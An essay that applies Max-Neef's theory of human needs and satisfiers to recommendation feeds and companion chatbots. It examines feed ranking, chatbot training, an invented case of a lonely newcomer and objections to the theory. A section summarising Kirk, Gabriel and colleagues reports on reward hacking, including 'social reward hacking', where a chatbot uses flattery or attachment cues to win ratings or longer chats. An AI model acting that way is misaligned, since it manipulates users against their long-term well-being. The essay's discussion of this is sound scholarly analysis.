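# AI feeds and companion chatbots as pseudo-satisfiers or violators of human needs

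## Needs, satisfiers and the two kinds of product

A pseudo-satisfier gives people a false sense of having met a need. A violator is something people use to meet a need, but over time it destroys the chance of meeting that need and makes other needs harder to meet. Both terms come from *Human Scale Development* (1991), by Manfred Max-Neef, Antonio Elizalde and Martin Hopenhayn. Its examples include arms races, indoctrination and charity.

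Two newer products, recommendation feeds and companion chatbots, raise the same question of whether people get what they are looking for or only the feeling of having got it. A recommendation feed is the stream of posts or videos that a platform such as X, Facebook or TikTok selects and orders for each user, largely by predicting what that user will react to. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that a company builds, or a person uses, for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. People turn to these products for company, a part in public life and a sense of what is going on in the world, which the theory calls affection, participation and understanding.

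### The problem the theory answered

The theory began as a response to Latin America's economic crisis of the mid-1980s. Much of the region owed foreign debts that Max-Neef and colleagues considered unpayable, and constant inflation had worn down public confidence in Brazil, Argentina, Bolivia and Peru. They blamed two schools of economic policy that had alternated for four decades. Developmentalism, which the United Nations' economic commission for the region promoted, relied on planning and industrialisation, while monetarism relied on free markets and, in their view, on repression to contain the social consequences. They granted that incomes had more than doubled in twenty-five years, but more than a third of the economically active population was still struggling with unemployment or underemployment.

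They thought part of the fault lay in what economists measure. Gross national product tracks the growth of objects, but their basic postulate was that development "is about people and not about objects". The best development process is therefore the one that most improves people's quality of life, which depends on how well people can meet their fundamental needs. According to Guillén Royo, in *Human Scale Development proposal*, their account of these needs appeared in the journal *Development Dialogue*, in Spanish in 1986 and in English in 1989, and the expanded book followed in 1991.

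### Needs stay the same and satisfiers change

Max-Neef and colleagues argue that fundamental human needs are few, can be classified, and are the same in every culture and period. Only the satisfiers, the ways of meeting those needs, vary. In their scheme, food and shelter are not needs but satisfiers of the need for subsistence, just as study and meditation are satisfiers of the need for understanding. A monk and a heavy consumer have the same needs and have chosen different ways of meeting them. Max-Neef and colleagues attribute the common belief that needs are endless and differ between cultures and periods to a confusion between needs and satisfiers.

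The list has nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness (which the source often calls leisure), creation, identity and freedom. One satisfier may serve several needs at once. In the source's example, a mother who breast-feeds her baby meets the infant's needs for subsistence, protection, affection and identity, but the situation is different if someone feeds the baby in a more mechanical way. A need may also call for several satisfiers.

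Apart from subsistence, the needs have no fixed order of importance, unlike those in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy. However, according to *Development and human needs* (Max-Neef, 2007, reprinted from a 1992 chapter), each need has a threshold below which the lack of it crowds out everything else. Hunger is the obvious case, but a total lack of affection can also drive people to self-destruction. A severely lonely person and a mildly bored one may therefore relate to the same product quite differently.

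*Human Scale Development* treats a need as a potential as well as a lack, so the need for affection is also a capacity for affection that a person exercises. It also uses the plural "poverties", since a person with enough money may still live in a poverty of affection or of understanding. Each such poverty, if it lasts, produces its own pathologies.

Max-Neef and his colleagues called their classification of nine needs provisional. They conceded that they lacked the data to be certain the needs are universal, and appealed to common sense and cultural sensitivity. They guessed that seven of the needs go back to the earliest humans and that identity and freedom developed later. The sociologist Julio Boltvinik, who reviews the theory in *Contribuciones de Max Neef et al. a la teoría de las necesidades* (2024), finds this evolutionary account weak and reductive. He also compared the list with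 eight other accounts of human needs. Understanding has close counterparts in most of them, but identity appears in only one, and freedom in none unless one interprets autonomy broadly enough to include it.

### The matrix

Max-Neef and colleagues gave examples of satisfiers in a matrix of thirty-six cells, with the nine needs as rows and four categories as columns. "Being" holds the attributes of a person or group. "Having" holds institutions, norms and other things people have, though not material tools. "Doing" holds actions. "Interacting" holds places and settings; the word stands in for the Spanish *estar*, which has no good English equivalent. The entries for three of the needs are as follows.

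| | Affection | Participation | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being | self-esteem, solidarity, respect, tolerance, generosity, receptiveness, passion, determination, sensuality, sense of humour | adaptability, receptiveness, solidarity, willingness, determination, dedication, respect, passion, sense of humour | critical conscience, receptiveness, curiosity, astonishment, discipline, intuition, rationality |
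| Having | friendships, family, partnerships, relationships with nature | rights, responsibilities, duties, privileges, work | literature, teachers, method, educational policies, communication policies |
| Doing | make love, caress, express emotions, share, take care of, cultivate, appreciate | become affiliated, co-operate, propose, share, dissent, obey, interact, agree on, express opinions | investigate, study, experiment, educate, analyse, meditate |
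| Interacting | privacy, intimacy, home, spaces of togetherness | settings of participative interaction, parties, associations, churches, communities, neighbourhoods, family | settings of formative interaction, schools, universities, academies, groups, communities, family |

These are only examples, and the authors expected other groups to fill in the cells differently, as people do in workshops that use the method. Even so, the entries imply a view of each need. Many of those under affection are things a person gives, such as care, generosity and appreciation. Expressing opinions is one of nine actions listed under participation, alongside proposing, dissenting and agreeing with others, and the "having" cell includes duties as well as rights. The entries under understanding include discipline and method as well as things to read. A product that supplies only what a person receives under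 one of these needs would cover part of that need at most.

Boltvinik finds the matrix attractive but underdeveloped. He observes that nearly everything under "being" is a virtue, an emotion or a character trait, and that health systems are listed as something an individual "has". It also bothers him that human relationships are placed under "having". This last objection has some force here, because it is easier to think of a chatbot as a friend if friendship is something a person can possess.

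### Five types of satisfier

Satisfiers differ in how they affect the need people use them to meet and how they affect the other eight. Max-Neef and colleagues distinguish five types on this basis and assign each a characteristic origin.

Violators, which *Human Scale Development* also calls destroyers, paradoxically make it impossible over time to meet the need they are meant to meet, and they make other needs harder to meet. An arms race is supposed to provide protection but impairs subsistence, affection, participation and freedom. Censorship is also meant to protect, but it damages understanding and participation, among many other needs. *Human Scale Development* lists six violators, all aimed at protection, and explains this by the fear people feel when that need goes unmet. It also makes the strong claim that violators are "invariably" imposed on people by others.

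Pseudo-satisfiers are less harmful than violators. They are defined by the false sensation that a need has been met, though they may "on occasion" also remove the possibility of meeting it in the medium term. Status symbols seem to meet the need for identity, stereotypes the need for understanding, and prostitution the need for affection. Pseudo-satisfiers generally reach people through advertising, propaganda or other persuasion.

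An inhibiting satisfier does meet its need, but usually to excess, which leaves little room for meeting others. An over-protective family provides protection but inhibits affection, understanding, participation, leisure, identity and freedom. Paternalism works similarly. With some exceptions, the authors trace this type to deep-rooted customs, habits and rituals.

Singular satisfiers meet one need and don't affect the others. For example, gifts meet the need for affection, insurance meets the need for protection, and voting meets the need for participation. Singular satisfiers come from institutions in the state, private or voluntary sector.

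Synergic satisfiers meet one need and help meet others at the same time. Breast-feeding is the first example. Popular education serves understanding and also stimulates protection, participation, creation, identity and freedom. Democratic community organisations serve participation and stimulate several other needs too. The authors say that synergic satisfiers come from a community's own choices, made from the bottom up, although the state can sometimes start the process. They call the other four types exogenous, meaning that they come to people from outside.

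In the 1992 version, Max-Neef lists fifty examples across the five types, only twelve of which are aimed primarily at affection, participation or understanding.

| | Affection | Participation | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | none | none | none |
| Pseudo-satisfiers | prostitution | formal democracy | stereotypes, aggregate economic indicators, indoctrination |
| Inhibiting satisfiers | none | none | authoritarian classroom |
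| Singular satisfiers | gifts | ballot | none |
| Synergic satisfiers | none | democratic community organisations, direct democracy | popular education, meditation |

None of the original examples is a violator of affection, so anyone who wants to call a feed or a chatbot one will have to argue from the definition. Affection has the least guidance of the three, with one pseudo-satisfier and one singular satisfier. Participation has more, and its examples show how fine the distinctions can be, since the ballot, formal democracy and direct democracy are each classed as a different type.

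Some of the placements are open to dispute. Boltvinik points out that exile can be an effective protection, and is sometimes the only one, which makes it an odd example of a violator. He thinks the authoritarian classroom does not even meet the need for understanding and belongs with the pseudo-satisfiers. He also doubts that every pseudo-satisfier on the list prevents people from meeting the need in question. He still considers the typology suggestive and potentially useful, but his objections show that a label is a judgement about effects. The typology was presented with brief, untested examples.

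### An app is an economic good

The scheme's third term, after needs and satisfiers, is economic goods, which are objects or artefacts that make a satisfier work better or worse. Studying, for instance, is a satisfier of the need for understanding, and books, laboratory instruments and computers are goods people use to study. Max-Neef and colleagues insist that satisfiers "are not the available economic goods". The three change at different speeds. Needs change about as slowly as the species does, satisfiers change with history and culture, and goods change with fashion.

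An app is an economic good. The satisfier is the practice it serves, and one app can serve several. A woman may open Facebook to see how her cousins abroad are doing, a way of pursuing affection. The same evening she may use it to argue about a planned road in her town, an attempt at participation, and then to watch cooking videos until she falls asleep, an attempt at leisure. People also use companion chatbots in different ways. One man confides in a chatbot every night because he has nobody else to talk to, another rehearses a difficult conversation he means to have with his brother, and a third makes up stories with it. There is no reason to expect one label to fit all of these uses.

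According to Boltvinik, the distinction between goods and satisfiers works when the satisfier is a human activity that goods support, as with studying and books, and becomes artificial elsewhere. A house protects the people in it without their doing anything, so the good meets the need directly. Most uses of an app are activities, so the distinction holds for them. But someone may regard the chatbot itself as a friend. Friendships are in the "having" cell for affection, so for this person the good and the satisfier are the same thing. The argument over companion chatbots is partly about whether that is possible.

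A good is not neutral just because it is a tool. In the theory, goods and satisfiers shape each other, since practices give rise to goods and those goods then change the practices. The theory includes a warning that when goods become ends in themselves, life ends up "at the service of artifacts". Boltvinik gives two contrasting examples. New means of transport, from the cart to the aeroplane, created much of the need to travel, whereas schools are essentially the same as two centuries ago despite computers and the internet. Whether a feed or a chatbot is closer to the transport case or the school case depends partly on how it works and what its makers have set it to achieve.

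### How a feed ranks posts

Most large platforms assemble a feed by gathering posts they could show a user, scoring each one, and arranging the best of them, with some adjustments and advertisements. X is an unusually open example because it released the code for its "For You" feed on January 19, 2026, as PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reported, and updated it in May.

In the documentation for that code, X (2026) describes two sources of posts. One is the accounts that the user follows. The other is the whole stock of posts on the platform, from which the system retrieves those that best match the user's past behaviour. Filters take out duplicates, old posts, posts that the user has already seen and anything from accounts that the user has blocked or muted. A model based on Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each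 remaining post in fifteen different ways. Eleven of these are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, sharing, clicking, following the author and dwelling, which means lingering on the post. The other four are signs of dislike: marking the post as not interesting, muting or blocking the author, and reporting. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

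The system gives positive weights to likes, reposts and shares, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. It also lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, so that one account does not fill the screen.

In an example with invented numbers, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. For a friend's holiday photograph, the model predicts a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of a block, for a score of 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. For a stranger's provocative opinion, it predicts a 5% chance of a like, a 6% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a block, for a score of 0.05 + 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.55, which puts the stranger's post first. Different weights could reverse the order, so the ranking depends heavily on the numbers the company chooses.

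The ranking thus targets engagement, the measured use of a product. Facebook's feed relies on predictions of the same kind. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists among them the likelihood that a user will skip a video channel or click "Show more". The signals behind these predictions include how many videos were skipped in a two-hour window and how often the user engaged with sports in the past thirty days. Engineers would like to know what people value, but they can seldom ask after every post, so they use engagement as a stand-in because they can record billions of clicks and viewing times. Some platforms try to correct for this. YouTube, for instance, combines the predicted viewing time with an estimate of how much the viewer will value the video.

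Platforms make money from engagement. They sell advertisers either views, which depend on how long users stay, or actions such as clicks and purchases, which make active users more valuable. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist, argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that these business models drive algorithm designers' decisions, and that the safest choices are sometimes not the most profitable.

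In his foreword to the Spanish edition, *Desarrollo a escala humana* (1994), Joan Martínez Alier remarks that neoclassical economists have no use for the word "need" and speak of the preferences that people reveal in markets. A ranking system that learns from clicks works on the same principle, treating clicks as revealed preferences. Max-Neef and colleagues objected that economists use preferences to avoid the issue of needs. A person may prefer, click on and return to something that leaves a need unmet, as a pseudo-satisfier does. High engagement is therefore compatible with all five types of satisfier, so it isn't enough to identify which type a product is.

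### How a companion chatbot works

A feed mostly chooses among things other people have made, while a companion chatbot writes its own side of the conversation, so there may be no other person involved.

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers first train to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then train it on human approval. Usually, people pick the better of two replies, and the developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well with that second model. Some companies also learn from their own users, through thumbs-up buttons or signs of engagement such as how long a conversation lasts. Developers turn the model into a companion by giving it a name and personality through written instructions, a store of facts about the user from earlier conversations, and often a voice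 or an animated face. People can also use a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT as a companion.

Companion apps earn money more directly than feeds do. Replika and Character.AI, two of the best known, let people talk for free and sell subscriptions for extra features. Subscribers who stop coming back will eventually stop paying, so the company has a reason to care about attachment even if it sells no advertising. This incentive is not necessarily bad, since people also keep paying for things that do them good.

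Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that AI can help meet people's unmet social needs, a proposal that a loneliness researcher writing in Fortune (2026) called "seductive". Approval ratings cannot settle that disagreement, because they record how a reply felt at that moment or how good it looked. A lonely user may sincerely give top marks to a conversation whether it helped them or left their need for affection unmet.

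## How to tell whether a product meets a need or only seems to

Each of the five labels is a claim about what a satisfier does to people's needs, so researchers can check it against evidence. To label a product, they would have to answer four questions:

1. Does felt satisfaction rise while the need stays unmet?
2. Does the chance of meeting the need shrink over time?
3. Does the product impair other needs?
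4. Did someone impose the product on people, did someone persuade them to use it, or did they take it up freely?

Felt satisfaction is a person's sense of having met a need, and it may be wrong. To check it, researchers need to measure how people feel during or just after use and, separately, how they are doing in the part of life that the need concerns. A single good moment can't show that someone has met a need. Max-Neef and colleagues think it inappropriate to call needs "satisfied" at all, because people go on living them out from day to day.

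A person's chance of meeting a need depends on their circumstances and abilities. For affection, these are whom they know, how much time they have for those people and how willing they are to get in touch. Someone can gradually lose all three and feel fine for a while, so researchers have to follow people for months.

Other needs require separate measurements. The social policy scholar Ian Gough argues in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* (2014) that people cannot trade one need off against another, since more education does not help someone who is starving. If he is right, a gain in affection doesn't make up for a loss of participation, and a single well-being score can hide that loss.

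The answers that mark each type are as follows.

| | Does it meet the need? | Chance of meeting the need later | Effect on other needs | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violator | no | destroyed over time | harmful | imposed by others |
| Pseudo-satisfier | no, but it feels as if it does | sometimes reduced | not part of the definition | advertising or other persuasion |
| Inhibiting satisfier | yes, usually to excess | intact | harmful | custom, habit or ritual |
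| Singular satisfier | yes | intact | none | institutions |
| Synergic satisfier | yes | intact | helpful | a community's own choice |

It makes more sense to label a product by its effects than by its origin. Max-Neef and colleagues claim that others always impose violators on people, which would exclude any app that people download of their own accord, however much damage it did. But the claim rests on six examples, and their definition of a violator mentions only effects. The origin can still help explain how people came to rely on the product.

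A person's use of a product can also have mixed origins. A father may join Facebook because his daughter's school posts its notices only there, open it more often because of the notifications, and freely choose to spend his evenings in a group about old motorcycles.

Some outcomes have no label. A man who tries a chatbot, finds it dull and deletes it has not met his need and doesn't think he has. A product may also meet the need it is meant to meet while helping with a second and making a third harder to meet. In cases like these, describing the effects is more useful than forcing a label.

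### An invented case

This case and its numbers are invented. Marta has recently moved to a new city. On a scale from 0 (not lonely) to 10 (extremely lonely), she rates her loneliness over the past week at 7. She spends ten hours a week with other people, six with friends and four in a choir. She downloads a companion chatbot and talks to it every night. Each chat lowers her loneliness by three points.

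Suppose Marta talks to a companion chatbot every day and feels better after each chat. If the company asks her how she feels before and after each one, it will record twenty-eight successes in four weeks, even if the relief is always gone by morning. A researcher could learn more by asking her at the end of the fourth week, before that day's chat, how lonely she has been over the past week, and by counting her hours with people. Whether the chatbot should be called a satisfier, a pseudo-satisfier or a violator then depends on both measures.

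| Loneliness after four weeks (7 at the start) | Weekly hours with people (10 at the start) | What changed in her week | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | she joined a neighbourhood group | synergic satisfier |
| 4 | 10 | nothing | singular satisfier |
| 4 | 4 | she left the choir and sees friends two hours less | inhibiting satisfier, if she now has the affection she needs |
| 7 | 10 | nothing | pseudo-satisfier |
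| 8 | 7 | she sees friends three hours less | pseudo-satisfier that is also reducing her chance of meeting the need |
| 8 | 2 | she left the choir and sees friends four hours less | violator, if the losses last |

In every row, Marta came to the chatbot through an advertisement, so we can't use the origin to tell the labels apart. The hours matter because time with friends affects her chance of meeting the need for affection, and time with the choir and the neighbourhood group also helps her meet the need for participation. The choir serves the need for creation too. Four weeks is too short to show that the chatbot is a violator, because she could still ring her friends in the fifth.

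The row where her loneliness and her hours both fall to 4 is the hardest to judge. If the chatbot really gives her affection, it is an inhibiting satisfier that crowds out the choir. If it only makes her feel that she has affection, it is a pseudo-satisfier whose effect lasts longer than an evening. Asking her about her loneliness again in the eighth week wouldn't show which it is, because loneliness is itself a feeling.

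A before-and-after comparison can also mislead. Suppose that similar newcomers without the chatbot go from 7 to 5 in the same four weeks, simply because they are settling in. If Marta goes from 7 to 6, she is less lonely than when she started but probably lonelier than she would have been without the chatbot:

estimated effect = (6 − 7) − (5 − 7) = +1 point of loneliness

One person's result could easily be due to chance or to something else in her life, so researchers need to compare groups, preferably with people assigned at random to use the product or go without it.

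### Television as a precedent

*Human Scale Development* appeared before recommendation feeds, but it classifies two kinds of television. Max-Neef and colleagues list commercial television as an inhibiting satisfier, because it meets the need for leisure at the expense of understanding, creation and identity. They list cultural television as a synergic satisfier, because it also stimulates understanding.

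The same television set can show both commercial and cultural television, which is a reason not to give all feeds one label, let alone all screens. A video feed that selects whatever keeps people watching longest resembles commercial television. If its operator instead ranked videos by how much viewers later said they had learned, the feed would be closer to cultural television, even on the same phone and with much of the same software.

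The book lists both kinds of television as satisfiers of leisure, so its treatment of them applies most directly to people who open a feed to relax. A woman who watches cooking clips to unwind, and keeps watching through the hour when she used to paint, is using an inhibiting satisfier. Her brother watches clips about a war to understand it, but comes away confident and mistaken. For him the feed is a pseudo-satisfier of understanding, like the stereotypes on the book's list.

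However, Max-Neef and colleagues give no evidence for either entry and don't define "commercial" or "cultural". A channel funded by advertising can broadcast an excellent documentary. Unlike a television broadcast, a feed also adapts to each viewer, so two people with the same app may see material as different as the output of two channels. An average across all users could therefore hide opposite effects.

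### Understanding the world and feeling understood

The need for understanding is the need to grasp how things are, and its satisfiers in the matrix include curiosity, teachers, study and experiment. Feeling understood by someone belongs instead with affection, alongside intimacy, receptiveness and the expression of emotions. Max-Neef and colleagues place getting to know oneself under identity.

People may bring several needs to one conversation with a chatbot. A man whose father has just been diagnosed with Parkinson's disease might ask what the drugs do, say how frightened he is, and wonder aloud why he has avoided visiting. A clear and correct answer about the drugs serves his need for understanding. A warm reply to his fear may serve his need for affection, or only seem to, but it won't teach him anything about the disease.

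The difference affects what researchers should measure. They can test understanding, but not affection, with questions that have right answers. If people who have read thirty posts about a strike feel well informed but can't say what the strikers are asking for, the posts have left them satisfied without meeting their need for understanding.

The two needs can also conflict. A chatbot that agrees with everything a user says may leave her feeling deeply understood but also more attached to a false belief. In this way, a product aimed at affection could impair another need. If a survey's only question were "Did you feel understood?", its results would suggest that the chatbot had met both needs.

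### A standard beyond felt satisfaction

If people can feel that they have met a need when they haven't, whether the need is met must depend on something other than that feeling. In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), the philosopher Len Doyal and Gough define needs as the conditions that people must meet to avoid serious harm. By serious harm they mean being fundamentally unable to pursue whatever one values or to take part in one's society, which is different from feeling anxious or unhappy.

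Doyal and Gough derive the rest of their theory by asking what anyone would require to pursue any goal. They identify two basic needs, which are enough physical health to act and autonomy, defined as the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. Autonomy depends on mental health, on understanding one's culture and what it expects, and on having opportunities to take part in significant social activities.

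On this view, whether someone needs a thing depends on facts about people and the world. A diabetic needs insulin even if she has never heard of it. Similarly, a man might need company without wanting any, or want to talk to a chatbot every night even though it meets none of his needs.

Satisfiers still differ between cultures, as they do for Max-Neef. Doyal and Gough connect universal needs to these varied satisfiers through "universal satisfier characteristics", the properties that make satisfiers work everywhere. Cuisines vary, for example, but all of them supply calories. Gough lists significant primary relationships and appropriate education among the things that support autonomy in every culture. For companion chatbots, this suggests asking which properties of a close relationship do people good, and which of those a chatbot has.

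Gough also argues that needs have thresholds, beyond which more of a satisfier brings no further benefit. This helps explain what it means to over-satisfy a need. Marta's third hour of chat in an evening may add nothing to what she gets from the first, and still take an hour from her sleep.

He also argues that deprived people often lower their desires to fit what they can get. This can make a fall in reported loneliness hard to interpret. After years of isolation, someone may stop expecting company and report as little loneliness as a person with close friends.

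The harm standard works better for severe cases than for mild ones. It would cover Marta if she could no longer bring herself to meet anyone, but might not cover a smaller loss of closeness. Under this standard, relationships also matter largely because they contribute to health and autonomy, whereas Max-Neef treats affection as a need in its own right. On his account, a healthy, capable person with a job but nobody to love clearly has an unmet need, which Doyal and Gough would find harder to show.

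Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, stays closer to people's experience. It holds that everyone has three psychological needs. Autonomy means acting in ways one endorses, which differs somewhat from Doyal and Gough's use of the word. Competence means feeling able to do things effectively. Relatedness, the closest counterpart to affection, means feeling both cared for and significant to others. A user who feels cared for by a chatbot may still not matter to anyone, so a good questionnaire would cover both.

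Gough sees this research as strong support for his own theory because psychologists independently concluded that basic needs are universal and comparable across cultures. But these researchers usually measure whether needs are met by asking people how they feel. Although their questions are more specific than "Are you satisfied?", they provide no way to tell whether a need is met beyond whether people feel it is.

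A model called METUX, short for Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience, applies self-determination theory to technology. Its questionnaires cover the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness in four settings: using the interface, doing a particular task, pursuing a wider activity and living one's life as a whole. An app can meet these needs in one setting and frustrate them in another. For example, a student might easily find the buttons in a video app, enjoy making clips and use them to stay in touch with friends. So far, the app supports all three needs. But if she then uses it compulsively and misses meals with her family, it frustrates her autonomy and relatedness in life as a whole.

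METUX counts the satisfaction during use as real, whereas Max-Neef's term "pseudo-satisfier" implies it is false. Both lead to much the same study design, in which researchers ask about a need both during use and in the rest of life. Doyal and Gough's argument is a reason to also gather facts that don't depend on anyone's mood. It would help to know how lonely Marta feels after a chat, how lonely she has been all month, and whether she has somebody who would collect her from hospital.

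### Needs in earlier work on AI

Other writers have applied theories of need to AI, though mostly without a classification of satisfiers. *Needs and Artificial Intelligence* (Human and Watkins, 2022) observes that people commonly want AI to serve human needs, but that developers rarely say what a need is or how they would know that a system had met one. The paper calls most AI "needs-blind" because needs are not among the inputs to the systems' calculations, so any help they give people in meeting their needs is a by-product. It also describes a tendency to build machinery that serves wants instead.

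Like Max-Neef, they separate needs from satisfiers. They also raise a difficulty in judging a product from outside. An AI system may infer from a person's behaviour that he is meeting a certain need when his experience is quite different. Behavioural data alone can't resolve this, because someone who messages a chatbot for three hours could be absorbed, desperate or using it to write a novel.

Human and Watkins call for measurable accounts of need but say they are opening a discussion, not offering answers. The four questions are more specific than anything in their proposal because they are about what a particular product does to a particular need. But their proposal also covers the needs of organisations and societies. For example, a feed could suit each of its users and still make it harder for a town to hold a common debate.

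*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with companionship. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people want or what is good for them. But a long relationship with an AI system can change what its user wants, the paper points out, and so change what the system should align with. It calls for "socioaffective alignment", which would take account of how the system and the user's psychology influence each other over time.

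They worry most about "social reward hacking". In AI research, reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess. A chatbot does the social version when it uses flattery or signs of attachment to get longer conversations or better ratings, to the detriment of the user's long-term well-being. Training a system to win approval can produce this behavior even if no one intends it.

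This makes it harder to tell whether people took up a product freely. Marta may choose the chatbot freely in January but be under its influence when she renews her subscription in June. Gough argues similarly about markets that if an institution shapes people's wants, those wants can't be used as an independent test of it. For the same reason, a user's ratings are less informative if the chatbot has helped form her idea of a good conversation.

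Kirk and colleagues also use self-determination theory to identify three dilemmas. For competence, they ask whether a companion should give users what they want now or challenge them for their long-term good. For autonomy, they ask how people can keep making their own choices while a system shapes their preferences. For relatedness, they weigh the comfort of AI companionship against the risk that people will withdraw from one another. These arguments are conceptual, supported by examples and earlier studies, and do not establish how often such harm occurs. They are a reason to measure change over months, since most research on how people respond to computers has used single sessions.

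### Objections to the classification

Max-Neef and colleagues expected the objection that their list of needs is arbitrary, so they set five conditions for an acceptable list. People must recognise the needs as their own. The list must be short but broad enough to include any fundamental need that people feel. Every satisfier must target at least one need. The list must help people notice needs that nothing around them meets, and satisfiers that get in the way of meeting needs. Finally, it must help them work out something better. Several different lists could meet these conditions, so meeting them shows that a list is useful, not that it is the only correct one.

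Agreement between lists of needs is better evidence than any single list. Gough reports that the development scholar Sabina Alkire found thirty-nine lists of the dimensions of human development, studied nine closely and found wide overlap. Gough's own theory includes close relationships and education, and treats participation in social life as people's most basic interest. The case for counting affection, understanding and participation as needs therefore doesn't depend on Max-Neef's list alone.

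In her review of Doyal and Gough's *A Theory of Human Need*, Kate Soper describes a trade-off between avoiding objections and giving guidance. A theory that names only very general goals will offend few people who think that needs vary between cultures, but it gives less guidance than a more specific theory, which is easier to accuse of bias. Hardly anyone would deny that people need affection, for example, but the claim that they need ten hours of company a week is much easier to dispute.

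The distinction between needs and satisfiers shows where the disagreement lies, though it doesn't solve this problem. Counting Marta's hours with people assumes that human company is an important way of satisfying her need for affection. That is reasonable to assume of most people, and researchers can test it by checking whether those who lose such hours do worse. The right number of hours will vary from person to person.

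Des Gasper, in *Manfred Max-Neef’s model of human needs understood as a practical toolkit*, sensibly treats the model as a tool for practical development work, not as academic philosophy or psychology. He notes that Max-Neef took the idea of fundamental needs, and the distinction between needs and satisfiers, from earlier authors, and added a richer treatment of satisfiers, including their effects on several needs at once. According to Cameron (2023), in *Manfred Max Neef’s Human Scale Development and Geoethics*, Gasper treats being, having, doing and interacting as prompts for thought and believes people can use the matrix despite its philosophical imperfections.

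This supports using the types to decide what to look for in a product, but it does not validate them as a measuring instrument. As a rough tool, they can start a good discussion among neighbours, but anyone who publicly calls a company's product a violator needs evidence of its effects.

Another complaint is that the labels "violator" and "pseudo-satisfier" build in moral disapproval. Many of the book's examples are also worded as judgments. Its inhibiting satisfiers include the overprotective family, the authoritarian classroom and obsessive economic competitiveness. An overprotective family protects too much by definition, so no evidence is needed to conclude that it does. Calling a product an "addictive feed" would likewise judge it before any evidence was considered.

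The book's treatment of aid shows how much a classification can depend on wording. Max-Neef and colleagues classify charity as a pseudo-satisfier of subsistence, but programmes that provide food and housing as singular satisfiers of the same need. A parcel of rice feeds a family equally well whether it is called charity or part of a food programme. Their later effects may differ, for instance if charity leaves people dependent on a donor's goodwill, but the book doesn't demonstrate this.

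The remedy is to describe the product neutrally, measure its effects and only then apply the label. Some evaluation will remain, because saying that someone has an unmet need implies that something is wrong. Gough regards this as an advantage over economic theories that treat a starving child's wish for water as equivalent to a collector's wish for another painting. Any disapproval should be directed at effects rather than people. Marta is doing nothing shameful by talking to a chatbot when she is lonely.

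Paternalism is a more serious worry. Doyal (1993), in *Thinking About Human Need*, concedes that self-proclaimed authorities have often used talk of needs to justify their power over others. Part of the attraction, according to Watkins and Human (2022) in *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, is that "I need coffee" implies that tea won't do, so whoever defines a need can also rule out alternatives. They add that an AI system that determined a patient's needs would have much more power than one that offered treatment options. A company could also abuse the idea by announcing that lonely people need its chatbot.

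Gough replies that identifying satisfiers requires people's knowledge of their own lives as well as expert knowledge. The researcher counting Marta's hours might record a serious loss when she stops spending six hours a week with her old friends. Marta might explain that they mocked her constantly and that the chatbot helped her find the courage to leave. Because her explanation would change the label, nobody should classify her use of the product without asking her. Who should have the final say is a separate question.

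Labeling a product a pseudo-satisfier or violator also doesn't mean that anyone should ban or restrict it. People may knowingly choose a pseudo-satisfier, as they may choose to buy a status symbol. But leaving everything to users' choices isn't neutral when companies design products to influence those choices. A finding that a chatbot relieves loneliness for an hour but has no effect over a month can help people decide for themselves.

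The last objection comes from the theory itself. Max-Neef and colleagues write that the way people experience their needs, and hence the quality of their lives, is ultimately subjective, which makes it hard to see how anyone's sense of satisfaction could be false. They answer that needs are subjective but universal, whereas preferences are subjective and particular to each person. One woman likes jazz and another doesn't, but both experience a need for affection, so we can make general judgements about that need.

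This answer explains how people can compare their needs, but not how someone could be mistaken about her own. To explain that, it helps to separate a feeling from what it is about. The man who feels well informed about a war does have that feeling, but he is wrong about the war. People can also revise their judgements. Someone may say in March that the nightly chats gave her what she needed, and in September that they had kept her from noticing how alone she was. Her later view isn't necessarily right, but the change shows that she doesn't treat her earlier feeling as final.

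Three preregistered studies in *Broad, subjective, relative* found that most speakers treat basic needs as at least partly subjective and at least partly relative. This is in tension with Gough's claim that needs are objective, but if needs are only partly subjective, a person can still be wrong about whether one is met. The scope for error varies by need and is greatest for understanding, because beliefs about the world can be false. Affection is harder, because feeling loved is a large part of what people want from it, and they disagree about whether it also matters that someone loves them.

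## Can a chatbot meet the need for affection? The arguments

Much of the argument about companion chatbots is over whether the need for affection requires being loved or only feeling loved. If feeling loved is enough, chatbots may already meet that need for some people. But a chatbot that loves nobody can't fully meet it if people need to actually be loved, however good the chatbot becomes at conversation. People also argue about what close relationships do, whether anyone can give affection to a machine, and what happens when businesses sell companionship.

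### Does somebody have to care?

The simplest argument against companion chatbots has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A person can meet the need for affection only through someone who cares about her.
2. A chatbot does not care about anyone.
3. Therefore a chatbot can only seem to meet the need, which makes it a pseudo-satisfier.

Many users would accept that chatbots don't care. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) reports that people form deep attachments to chatbots while denying that the chatbots have "real" human qualities. In *Can Chatbot Friendships Make Us Happy?* (2025), the philosopher Michael Meyer argues that producing a plausible next word is not the same as understanding a person, and that understanding human emotions probably requires having something very like them. In *Digital loneliness* (2024), Jacobs argues that caring requires some idea of what it is to fare well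 or badly, which a chatbot lacks.

The argument depends more on caring than on understanding. A system might explain a woman's grief to her better than her brother could and still not care whether she recovers. Neither philosopher permanently rules out a caring machine, and Jacobs concedes that the debate about robot consciousness is still basically a matter of belief. Chatbot output can't settle that debate, because chatbots learn from text in which people express affection and could produce "I missed you" whether or not they had missed anyone.

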